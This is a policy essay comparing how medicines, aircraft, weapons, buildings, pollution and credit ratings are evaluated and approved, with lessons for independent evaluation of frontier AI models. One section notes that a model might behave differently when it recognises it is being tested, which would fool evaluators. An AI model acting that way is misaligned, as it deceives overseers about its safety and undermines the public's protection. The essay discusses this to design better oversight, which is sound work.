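In March 2025 the British government announced it would abolish NHS England, which runs England's health service day to day, and return its work to the Department of Health and Social Care. A 2012 law had set it up at arm's length from ministers, partly to keep politicians out of routine management. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, said abolishing it would bring the health service back under democratic control. Ministers also complained that the two organizations duplicated each other's work, and promised to spend the savings on patient care.

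NHS England is a statutory body, so only Parliament can abolish it. The government expected the whole change to take about two years, which would mean finishing in 2027.

The decision fits a wider pattern. Andrews, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Government*, observe that governments have considerably tightened their oversight of executive agencies they had set up to escape it. They also note that while some critics object to fragmented agencies, others complain that very large departments lack focus. A reversal is weak evidence that the original split failed, because governments also reorganize for political reasons. The promised savings from this merger are a forecast, and the long waits for treatment that made the health service a political problem had other causes too, such as the pandemic and years of tight budgets.

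The same complaint about duplication could nonetheless arise in AI. Voters blamed ministers for waiting times regardless of who legally ran the hospitals, so ministers had good reason to keep staff who could check on NHS England. If a deployment authority keeps its own specialists to question an evaluator's findings, a later government looking for savings could easily mistake them for waste.

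## Experiments on blame and on auditors' honesty

Norwegian newspapers blamed the central government less for health-care problems once separate enterprises ran the hospitals, but much else changed over those years. An experimenter can show people one failure, vary only who was in charge of the service, and record whom they blame. Researchers have also tested auditors' honesty in a field experiment. They assigned auditors to some factories, let others hire their own, and then measured the pollution again to check the auditors' reports.

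### Blame for a broken street

James, Jilke and colleagues, in *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure* (2016), asked 1,000 people in England to imagine living in a town where elected politicians used taxes to pay for street maintenance. Everyone saw the same three photographs of badly damaged roads and, on average, rated the streets about 9 out of 100. Each person then read one of four versions of a notice from the council's website. Three versions named either the politicians, a unit inside the council or a private contractor as the day-to-day manager of the work. The fourth left this out. Participants then rated how much the politicians were to blame, from 0 to 100.

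| Who managed the work | Average blame of politicians | Difference from politicians managing it (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 80.6 | |
| Private company under contract | 77.9 | −2.7 (−6.3 to +0.9) |
| Unit inside the council | 76.4 | −4.2 (−7.8 to −0.5) |
| No information | 75.4 | −5.2 (−8.8 to −1.5) |

Delegating the work to an internal unit lowered blame on politicians by about 4 points compared with politicians managing it themselves. Contracting it to a private firm lowered blame by less, and that reduction could easily be due to chance. James and colleagues suggest that English citizens distrust private firms in public services and so blame politicians for choosing them. But the two reductions do not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment is weak evidence that internal delegation reduces blame and contracting does not. With 250 people in each group,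 the experiment had only about a 30 percent chance of detecting a true reduction of 2.7 points, and it would have needed about 920 per group for an 80 percent chance.

In a larger replication, contracting with a private firm did reduce blame of politicians. Walker, James and colleagues (2024), in *A cross-cultural replication of “citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure”*, ran the experiment with 3,600 people in the original Western setting and in Hong Kong and South Korea. Blame shifted less in East Asia, as the researchers had expected from cultural differences. The simplest reading of the two experiments is that contracting has a modest effect, which the first was too small to detect.

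In *Where Do Citizens Place Blame for Service Delivery Failure?*, Lee and Kim (2024) found something similar among more than 1,500 Americans. Participants tended to blame public bodies less for a failed service when a public-private partnership had delivered it than when the government had delivered it alone.

Splitting up AI oversight would also put more organizations between elected leaders and whoever makes a mistake. In *Citizen Attributions of Blame in Third-Party Governance*, Marvel and Girth (2015) expected people to see politicians as less in control, and so blame them less, when this chain was longer or when a private contractor provided the service. Their survey experiment gave this theory only mixed support, so a government can't count on an extra body to protect it from blame.

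The shifts in the English experiment were small, and politicians' blame scores were above 75 in every version. This may be partly because the score covered the standards and budget for the roads, which politicians control no matter who manages the repairs. Similarly, a government that wrote the AI safety standard itself but left testing to private evaluators would probably still get the blame for a poor standard.

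The largest difference in the table is between politicians who managed the work and those whose role the notice didn't mention. A minister who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to refuse a visible power to approve AI models, even if someone in government should have it.

### Passing on an unfair choice

Blame shifted much more in a laboratory game in which players had to pay to punish each other. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four, each with a dictator (the usual term for the player who divides the money), a deputy and two receivers. The group had 20 points, worth about $2.40 each. A fair split gave everyone 5 points, while an unfair split gave the dictator and the deputy 9 each and the receivers 1 each. The dictator could choose a split or leave the choice to the deputy, who couldn't refuse. A randomly chosen receiver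 could then give up one point to deduct up to 7 from the other players.

When the dictator chose the unfair split, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from the dictator and 0.75 from the deputy. When the dictator delegated and the deputy chose the unfair split, they took 1.31 from the dictator and 3.96 from the deputy. The two players together lost about 5 points in both cases, so delegation shifted blame from the dictator to the deputy without reducing the total.

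Dictators took advantage of this. The share who delegated was 17 percent when receivers could not punish and 56 percent when they could. Delegation was the most profitable choice, with an expected payoff of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. In a version with ten rounds, delegation rose from 53 percent in the first five rounds to 66 percent in the last five, and receivers did not learn to punish it more.

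However, unfair outcomes were not noticeably more common when dictators could delegate. They occurred in 39 percent of groups with that option and 38 percent without it, although each figure comes from fewer than 40 groups. In this game at least, delegation harmed accountability, because dictators who delegated mostly escaped the consequences.

Bartling and Fischbacher explain the punishments with a simple measure of responsibility. Each player's share depends on how much that player's action raised the probability of the unfair outcome. In the main game, delegating raised that probability from 39 to 40 percent and the deputy's choice then raised it to 100 percent, so the dictator bears about 2 percent of the responsibility. In another version, dictators could reach the unfair split only by delegating. Delegating then raised the probability from 50 to 64 percent, which gives the dictator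 29 percent of the responsibility. Receivers directed 25 percent of their punishment of the two players at the dictator in the main game and 35 percent in the other version. The measure predicts the direction of this change, but receivers held delegating dictators more responsible than it implies.

A developer that hires an evaluator known for leniency greatly raises the probability of a bad release, so by this measure the developer should take much of the blame. The public can assign blame this way only if it knows who chose the evaluator and how that evaluator judged earlier models. A public record of both would make it harder for a developer to avoid blame by choosing a lenient evaluator.

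People sometimes blame an intermediary for an unfair outcome it could not prevent. Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, let dictators delegate to an intermediary who could choose only between two unfair splits. Selfish dictators who delegated still received less punishment and earned more than those who chose directly, and receivers punished the intermediary more than when the dictator had chosen. CAISI would be in a comparable position under OpenAI's blueprint, since people might blame it for a release it could not block.

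Some attempts to shift blame backfire. Garofalo and Rott, in *Shifting blame?*, had either the decision maker or a spokesperson announce an unfair split. When blame could be shifted, receivers punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily if the spokesperson made the announcement. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to the way spokespeople delivered the news.

Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, objects that dictator games measure blame only indirectly, through reactions to an unequal division of money. The receivers in Zurich also knew who had decided what, whereas after an AI failure the developer, the evaluator and the deployment authority would probably disagree about that. The games are therefore a poor guide to how much blame would shift. Their results do match most of the surveys on the direction of the shift, and they show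 that people will delegate to avoid punishment.

### Factories that hired their own auditors

An honest evaluator might prevent the kind of failure that leads to blame. The best evidence on what makes evaluators honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the High Court introduced yearly pollution audits for highly polluting factories in 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, much as a developer would under the FRONTIER Act.

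The scheme had formal safeguards. Auditors needed a certificate from the state regulator, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But factories that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480 at the time). A proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

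Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the arrangement at about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, for two years. The new arrangement had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
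- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to measure 20 percent of the readings again, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced visits to a sample of these factories, so the researchers could check the audits in both groups against independent measurements.

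The hired auditors reported false readings. They reported that 93 percent of factories were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the engineers found that 59 percent were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' readings. A reading just under the limit met the rule without being suspiciously low. The next table covers all the pollutants.

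| | Factory hires the auditor | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| False reports of compliance (the difference) | 29% | 5% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported | about 35% | about 86% |

The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. The last row follows from the others if auditors never reported a violation where the engineers found none. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more violations under the new arrangement than for factories that had hired them. The result therefore cannot be explained merely by the experiment attracting more honest firms.

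The reporting rates from Gujarat can replace one of the invented numbers in the earlier comparison of insiders and outsiders. In that comparison, an insider stopped 41 percent of dangerous models, while an outsider with good access that reported 95 percent of the dangers it found stopped 68 percent. If the outsider reported only 35 percent, as Gujarat's hired auditors did, it would stop 25 percent of dangerous models, fewer than the insider. If it were as honest as the auditors under the new arrangement, it would stop 62 percent. The 35 percent rate is probably too pessimistic for AI evaluators, who publish some of their findings and have reputations to protect. But the comparison suggests that an outsider that depends on the developer's goodwill can be worse than the developer's own staff.

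Factories under the new arrangement also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (95 percent interval about 0.02 to 0.41). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. Much of the estimated difference comes from a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings roughly halves the estimate, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

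The dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The way the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this. It threatened to close a factory or cut off its utilities over 70 percent of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 percent of the time when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed what factories did only where the factories expected a serious penalty. OpenAI's blueprint lets a developer release a model despite an adverse finding, so more honest evaluation under it might change little beyond what the public knows.

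Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new arrangement cost $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits. They warn that these estimates depend on strong assumptions, and that the results could weaken over a longer period if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

### Why the whole package matters

The experiment can't show how much each part of the new arrangement contributed, because every factory in it had randomly assigned auditors, pooled payment at a higher fee and repeat measurements, and all of them had accuracy bonuses in the second year.

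Two comparisons hint at the effects of the bonuses and of checking auditors' readings. Under the new arrangement, the pollution auditors reported fell during the first year, then rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. Among auditors still hired by the factories they audited, those who had recently had a reading checked reported more accurately afterward. Neither comparison was randomized, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

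Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform support one another. If factories still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when someone checks their readings. Without checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and do no more work. Random assignment alone would leave auditors with too little money to take proper measurements.

This is a problem for proposals that adopt one part at a time. The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on the threat of losing a licence to keep IVOs honest. Gujarat had a similar threat before the experiment, and hired auditors still falsely reported 29 percent of readings. ARI's plan, with its public fund and government-assigned second evaluator, is closer to the package tested in Gujarat.

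Random assignment may also be harder to arrange for AI. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked in the experiment's two regions, and enough of them volunteered that the researchers could assign the work randomly. If only three or four organizations can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, a developer will get the same ones repeatedly even if a lottery assigns them. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business. This would suit frontier AI, but it would also create the long relationships that make collusion easier.

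### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Gujarat's auditors charged little, and the regulator barely read their reports. Credit rating agencies sell opinions that investors study closely, so they should have more reason to protect their reputations. In 1970, Moody's switched from charging investors to charging the companies that issue bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974.

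Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings before S&P did, and Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) used the gap as a natural experiment in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

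Ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, which saved issuers roughly 0.1 percentage points in interest, or $51,000 a year for the average bond in the sample. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that posed a greater conflict of interest, which were those likely to bring in higher fees and, as Jiang and colleagues also report, those of lower credit quality.

Because Moody's rated the same bonds, a general improvement in companies' finances can't explain the change. The higher ratings might have corrected for S&P being too strict before 1974, but such a correction would probably have affected ordinary bonds too, not just the ones with the most at stake. The shift was far milder than the false reporting in Gujarat, which fits the idea that reputation reduces a hired evaluator's bias without eliminating it.

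Bias can also arise inside a single organization. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang on how one rating agency assessed collateralized debt obligations, which are securities built from pools of debt. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than its ratings team, which was closer to the business side, and the gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. Similarly, a developer's safety staff could be right about a model and still lose the argument over its release.

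Changing who pays may only change the direction of the bias. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Financial rules require some investors to hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so those who want the higher yield benefit from a generous rating. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarizes an experiment in which participants' ratings favored their investor clients' interests, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors.

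A government that pays AI evaluators from a common pool would have interests too. It might want a national champion's model released quickly, or a disfavoured company's model held back. The researchers in the Gujarat experiment raised the money and assigned the auditors themselves, so they did not test a pool run by officials with a stake in the result.

The Progressive Policy Institute, a US think tank, defends having issuers pay for their credit ratings. It argues that this model gives markets a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, and that even in the 2008–2009 crisis, mortgage securities with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This shows that the agencies ranked the securities in broadly the right order, but they could still have rated all of them too generously. An investor choosing between two bonds may need only the right order, but a deployment authority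 has to know whether a model is safe enough to release, and inflated scores could put every model above the threshold.

### Checking an AI evaluator's work

The engineers in Gujarat could expose a false report because they tested for the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same points in the factory and with the same methods. AI is easier to check in one respect, because a second evaluator can test an identical copy of the model, while a factory's emissions change from week to week. If the first evaluator keeps full records, the second can rerun the same prompts and see whether the reported scores are real. This should catch an evaluator that invents results or leaves out the bad ones.

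It would not reveal a danger that the tests failed to bring out. Suppose a model gives dangerous help once in 10,000 attempts, and two evaluators each make 1,000 attempts. Each has about a 10 percent chance of seeing the danger, so if the first sees it, the second will still miss it about nine times out of ten, even if both are honest and careful. Gujarat's bonus formula, which rewarded agreement with the second measurement, would cut the pay of the evaluator that found the problem. An AI scheme should instead let an evaluator prove a danger by reproducing it from the records, and should never treat a second evaluator's clean result as disproving the first's finding.

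A model might also behave differently because it is being tested. Likewise, factory auditors arranged their visits in advance, and Duflo and colleagues point out that a factory could run its pollution controls that day and switch them off later. The engineers' unannounced visits were a good answer to this. Surprise is less useful with a model, because the prompts themselves may reveal the test. A second evaluator who used similar prompts would get the same reassuring answers, and the bonus formula would rate both evaluators as perfectly accurate.

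Duflo and colleagues mention another way to check a monitor, which Rahman proposed in a theoretical paper in 2012. Whoever hires the monitor secretly and randomly changes the thing being monitored, and sees whether the monitor reports the change. Duflo and colleagues thought repeat measurements were a good substitute in Gujarat because pollution varies by itself. Rahman's method seems better suited to AI, where repeat measurements are a weaker check. The planted dangers that could test a whole oversight system could also test a single evaluator, if a government slipped them into the evaluator's normal work and based its pay or future assignments on how many it found.

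Records of real use provide another check, since a model in ordinary use is not under test. A regulator could sample conversations after release, with protections for users' privacy, and compare the model's behaviour with what the evaluator had reported. Part of the evaluator's fee could be withheld until that comparison was done. This would work for common harms that show up within months. A rare catastrophic ability might never appear in the sample, so regulators would have to rely mostly on the planted dangers for those risks.

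## How medicines, aircraft, weapons and buildings are tested and approved

Regulators of medicines, aircraft, weapons and buildings have had decades to work out who should test a dangerous product and who should approve it. Their systems differ in how independent the evaluator is of the company that builds the product and of the official who approves it. An evaluator can be independent of one but not the other, and the four industries have tried most of the combinations.

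### Medicines, with one agency or two

Drug companies run and pay for their own clinical trials, so the builder does most of the testing. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both evaluates the results and approves or rejects the drug. Companies send it data on individual patients, and its reviewers often redo the analysis.

In the EU, separate bodies assess and authorize medicines. The European Commission bases its decision on an assessment by the CHMP, the European Medicines Agency's committee of experts from the member states, according to the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *Our Involvement in the CHMP*. A second committee, made up of national governments, votes on the Commission's draft decision. The Commission usually decides within 67 days of the CHMP's opinion, according to *European CHMP Opinions and MAA Updates* in the trade publication Pink Sheet.

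Lecanemab, which Eisai and Biogen sell as Leqembi, slows early Alzheimer's disease slightly and can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. After 18 months in the main trial, patients on the drug had declined 0.45 points less on an 18-point scale than patients on a placebo. Experts can reasonably disagree about whether the benefit is worth the risk.

Eisai applied for full US approval and EU authorization of its Alzheimer's drug Leqembi in January 2023. The FDA, which had already provisionally approved the drug, granted full approval in July. A year later the European Medicines Agency's human medicines committee (CHMP) recommended refusal because it thought the benefits did not outweigh the risks, as Citeline reported in *EU Blow For Alzheimer's Drug Leqembi*. Eisai appealed, and in November 2024 the committee reversed its opinion for patients with at most one copy of the gene variant ApoE4,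 according to EMA's *Leqembi recommended for treatment of early Alzheimer's disease*. People with two copies face the highest risk of brain swelling and bleeding.

Before deciding, the Commission asked the CHMP to consider new safety information and to check that the wording of the precautions was clear enough. EMA (2025) replied that the opinion did not need updating. The member states' committee then fell short of a qualified majority on 21 March, and Alzheimer Europe (2025), a group of patient associations, complained to the responsible commissioner about the delays. An appeal committee also returned "no opinion" on 7 April, since neither side had 55 percent of the states with 65 percent of the population. The decision then reverted to the Commission (Alzheimer Europe, *After Appeal Committee "no opinion" on lecanemab*, 2025), which authorized the drug on 15 April, 152 days after the CHMP's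 opinion.

The separate decision therefore took more than twice the usual time without changing the committee's advice, but it took up less than a fifth of the 27 months between application and authorization. The rest was evaluation, and a single European agency with the power to approve drugs would have needed that time too. The member states took no collective position on the drug, which spared them responsibility for the result. There was still a decision because the rules specify who decides when a committee cannot.

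The Commission almost always follows the CHMP's advice, though there seems to be no published count. The best-known exception is Orphacol, a French company's drug for a rare inherited liver disorder. Citeline's *European Commission defends non-approval of orphan drug* describes how the Commission refused to approve it, going against both the CHMP and the member states' committee. The EU's General Court annulled the refusal in 2013, and the Commission then authorized the drug. The Commission can also return an opinion to the CHMP, as it did in 2024 with advice not to renew Translarna, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease. The CHMP repeated its advice and the Commission accepted it in March 2025, so the drug stayed on sale more than a year longer than the CHMP wanted. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Commission has the formal authority, but most of the real authority lies with the CHMP.

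An earlier Alzheimer's drug, aducanumab, exposed a weakness of the American model. In November 2020 the FDA's outside advisers voted overwhelmingly that the evidence was not good enough, and the agency's statisticians had reached the same view. FDA leaders approved the drug anyway in June 2021 because it cleared a protein from the brain, which they considered reasonably likely to help patients. A congressional investigation later found that FDA staff had worked unusually closely with Biogen, the drug's maker, and that the two had jointly prepared a briefing document for the advisers. In Europe, the CHMP recommended refusal, and Biogen gave up the drug in 2024.

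So a joint agency can overrule its evaluators just as a separate authority can. Outsiders learned of this case because the FDA holds its advisory meetings in public and publishes its reviewers' memos.

The American system is faster on average. Downing and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2017 that the median review of a new drug took 306 days at the FDA and 383 at the EMA. The 77-day difference is close to the time the Commission's step usually takes, although the agencies also differ in staffing and procedure. Errors are harder to compare because the agencies receive different applications and may approve the same drug for different patients.

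Neither system keeps the evaluator entirely apart from the builder. Companies consult both agencies about trial design before applying for approval, which prevents wasted trials but lets an agency shape evidence it will later judge. The European Ombudsman found that EMA should be more open about these early contacts to maintain public trust. An AI evaluator would have the same problem if it helped a developer design safeguards and then tested them.

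### Aircraft and Boeing's own inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft builders do much of the evaluation themselves. It approves each aircraft design by issuing a type certificate, and every plane built to that design then needs an airworthiness certificate before delivery (Airways). Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets company employees do certification work on its behalf. FAA (2026) describes Boeing's unit as "an independent group within the company that represents the FAA", but Boeing pays the salaries of the unit's members. Delegation is practical because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA could hardly hire enough people to check every part.

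Two crashes of the then-new 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a faulty reading. Boeing originally designed MCAS to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. It later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at low speeds, but the safety assessment it had given the FAA still described the weaker version.

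A panel of aviation regulators from several countries reported in October 2019 that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, so the agency could not judge the system as a whole. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. In September 2020, the House transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had called the result catastrophic. At least four of the employees acting for the FAA knew about this, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency.

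The committee also cited an internal 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the authorized employees who responded said they felt undue pressure. But the FAA had faults too. A few dozen of its staff oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people, and FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists on other safety questions.

Responsibility proved hard to assign to individuals. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines. Prosecutors charged only one employee, and a jury acquitted him.

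Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA now approves the employees who act on its behalf, and supervisors who interfere with them can be penalized. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. The FAA cannot delegate certain findings about critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. An expert panel created by the law reported in 2024 that Boeing's changes had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against the authorized employees, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through decisions about pay and furloughs.

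Independent certification did not catch every defect. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had left out four bolts. The FAA had issued that plane's certificate. The cabin lining would have hidden where the bolts belonged by the time of a final inspection.

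In September 2025 the FAA began to let Boeing issue certificates for new planes again. FAA (2025) announced that the agency and Boeing would issue them in alternating weeks for some 737 MAX and 787 planes. After eight months, the FAA said that findings from its weeks and Boeing's were comparable, and it let Boeing issue certificates for all new planes of both models from 20 July 2026. The FAA continues to inspect and audit Boeing's production.

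Alternating weeks was a good way to test delegation, because the same factories supplied both groups of planes. An AI regulator could similarly take turns with a developer's own staff in evaluating minor updates. In the FAA's trial, however, Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the two sets of inspectors, and similar findings could also mean that both missed the same hidden faults. The trial also covered only production quality, whereas the fault behind the two crashes was in the design.

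### Weapons and an evaluator without a veto

In the US Department of Defense, different offices develop, test and approve weapons. A programme office in one of the military services develops a weapon with a contractor. The service's test agency then runs operational tests. These examine whether the weapon is useful in combat as well as whether it meets its specifications, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, by the watchdog group POGO. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) approves the test plans for major weapons and reports independently on the results. A different senior official decides whether to start full production. By law, that official must wait for DOT&E's report but need not follow it.

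Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office in 1983. A letter to the defense secretary from Senator Warren's office (2026) says scandals led to the decision, including rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun that failed tests. The testing office's director reports to both the secretary and Congress, so the office running a weapons programme cannot keep a bad test result to itself.

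The US military services have often gone ahead despite bad test results. In July 2015 the Marine Corps declared its version of the F-35 fighter ready for combat, based partly on a trial aboard a ship. Days earlier, the director of the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) had written that the trial was not an operational test and could not show that the aircraft was ready. The office also warned for years that the Navy's Littoral Combat Ship was unlikely to survive intense combat. The Navy kept buying the ships, then began to retire them early, including one after less than five years in service.

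Overriding the evaluators can also turn out well. In October 2001 DOT&E judged the Predator drone neither effective nor suitable for operations. The US was already using it over Afghanistan, where commanders valued it and wanted more. The evaluators' criticisms were justified, since the drone performed poorly in bad weather and many had crashed. But commanders who needed to watch a target for hours had few alternatives, and testing could not determine how much weight to give that need.

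Critics complain that DOT&E slows programmes down. When Congress's auditors looked into this in 2015, the services reported significant disputes with the office over about 40 of some 450 programmes. That suggests serious conflict was uncommon, although the services may not have reported every delay.

The office's independence did not protect its staff from cuts, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered on 27 May 2025. The Department of Defense memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said that a review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that hindered the rapid delivery of weapons. MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* reports a promised saving of more than $300 million a year. The Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that authorized civilian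 posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. Land warfare had 19 posts before the cuts and 5 in January. The number of weapons programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173, for several reasons.

Remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know, and that this raised the risk of delivering weapons with undocumented faults. The cuts also stopped work on a contract with the organization that managed the test data, so for about two months staff had trouble getting the data. GAO also found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes. The staff have an interest in a larger office, and they describe a risk rather than an actual failure, but the loss of specialists and the interrupted access to data do not depend on their opinion.

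Some programmes may avoid the evaluator altogether. DOT&E staff worried that the services could avoid certain tests by using a faster route for buying weapons. According to Senator Warren's office, only 15 of about 110 programmes on that route were under DOT&E's oversight in February 2026. Her office also wrote that the department had removed all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from its website by the end of July.

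Congress responded to the cuts with a law that requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. An AI evaluator inside a government department would need similar protection, because someone who cannot legally suppress its reports may still be able to cut the staff who write them.

### Buildings and inspectors who compete for clients

In England, building control bodies check plans, inspect sites and certify finished work. The Building Control Independent Panel (2026) traces the current system to a 1984 law that let private firms compete with local councils. The panel counts nearly 250 council services and about 80 private firms. For most buildings, the client or builder can choose which one to use. Manufacturers pay other private bodies to test and certify products such as cladding and insulation.

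A fire on 14 June 2017 killed 72 people at Grenfell Tower, a council-owned London apartment block that had been covered in flammable cladding during a refurbishment. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found failures at every check the cladding and insulation should have gone through.

Arconic, which made the cladding panels, had test results showing that they burned much more dangerously in one form than in another, but it withheld the results from the British Board of Agrément, which certified the panels. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, had its product tested in 2014 at the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory. The test wall contained fire-resistant boards placed where they would help it pass. The inquiry found that BRE was complicit in this and that its report left out the boards. It also found that the British Board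 of Agrément was too willing to accommodate its customers.

Privatization can explain only part of this. BRE became private in 1997, but the inquiry traced its poor practice in testing external walls back to 1991. The government also mishandled a clear warning. In 2001 similar panels burned violently in a test it had commissioned, and it neither published the result nor tightened its guidance.

The council's own building control team, not a private inspector, approved the refurbishment, and it failed to challenge the unsafe design. The Hackitt panel sees an inherent conflict when a council both leads a building project and enforces the rules on it. The inquiry also found that private inspectors had a commercial incentive to win and keep clients, and that competing with them put councils under the same pressure. Many builders came to regard inspectors as advisers. The panel wrote that nobody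 designing the system from scratch would let builders choose their own regulator, and it wants to end that choice in the long term.

The panel also describes private firms that charge too little, inspect too seldom and then return unfinished projects to the council. Councils, unlike private firms, have to enforce the rules, so a council may become responsible for a building it has never inspected.

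Responsibility for building rules, construction products and the fire service was also split among government departments, while councils and private firms handled inspections. The inquiry concluded that this system was too complex and fragmented, and recommended a single construction regulator under one minister. It listed twelve functions for the regulator, including the testing and certification of products.

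The government accepted ten of the twelve, according to *The Single Construction Regulator Prospectus* (UK housing ministry, 2025). It refused to let the regulator test and certify products or issue certificates of compliance. In *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report: Government response* (UK government, 2025), it argued that this would create "a new conflict of interest within the regulator". Inside Housing's *Government to introduce new single construction regulator* explains that the body that tested a product would also judge whether the testing was good enough.

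That conflict is real, and ARI's plan for a single AI department has it too. But the government's choice leaves testing with private companies whose conflicts of interest the inquiry documented. MHCLG's *Construction Products Reform White Paper* (2026) offers a partial remedy. It would require testing bodies to hold a licence and act in the public interest, and would build some public testing capacity for enforcement and research. Licensing alone did little to make Gujarat's pollution auditors honest, so the public testing capacity may matter more. A public laboratory could retest products that a private body had passed, and it would avoid the conflict that worries the government if it stayed outside the regulator.

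These reforms will take years. The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* says that the Building Safety Regulator, which handles high-rise and other higher-risk buildings, became a separate public body in January 2026 and will form the basis of the new single regulator. Tresham, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, does not expect that regulator before 2028. Under the stricter approval process, applications to build new high-rises in 2025 commonly took more than six months, against a target of 12 weeks. Weak approval, however, has been costly. MHCLG's central estimate for fixing unsafe external walls is £16.6 billion.

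### Which separation does more

| System | Who evaluates | Who approves | Evaluator's distance from the builder | Evaluator's distance from the approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medicines | FDA, using the company's trials | FDA | Separate | Same agency |
| EU medicines | EMA's committee, using the company's trials | European Commission | Separate | Separate |
| US aircraft designs | Boeing's authorized staff and the FAA | FAA | Partly the same company | Partly the same agency |
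| New 737 MAX and 787 planes | Boeing's authorized staff | The same staff, for the FAA | Same company | Same unit |
| US weapons | Service test agencies and DOT&E | Senior acquisition official | Separate offices, same department | Separate offices, same department |
| Most English buildings | Council or private firm | The same body | Builder chooses the evaluator | Same body |
| UK product certification | Private testing and certification bodies | Often the same body | Manufacturer pays the evaluator | Often the same body |

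The 737 MAX crashes and the Grenfell fire both followed evaluations by people who depended on the builder for wages or fees. Some of these evaluators had evidence of danger and did not report it. The inquiries traced how dependence led to silence, so the cases are stronger evidence for separating builder from evaluator than their number suggests. But US airlines had an excellent safety record for many years under the same system of delegation, so dependence does not often lead to disaster.

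The case for separating the evaluator from the approver is weaker. The Commission rarely departs from the CHMP's advice, though the committee may be more careful because it could face awkward questions. A more dependable benefit is that separation leaves a record when the approver overrides the evaluator. When an official buys a weapon that DOT&E has criticized, members of Congress can read the criticism and ask why. An agency that does both jobs can provide much of the same record by publishing its evaluators' views before it decides, as the FDA partly does.

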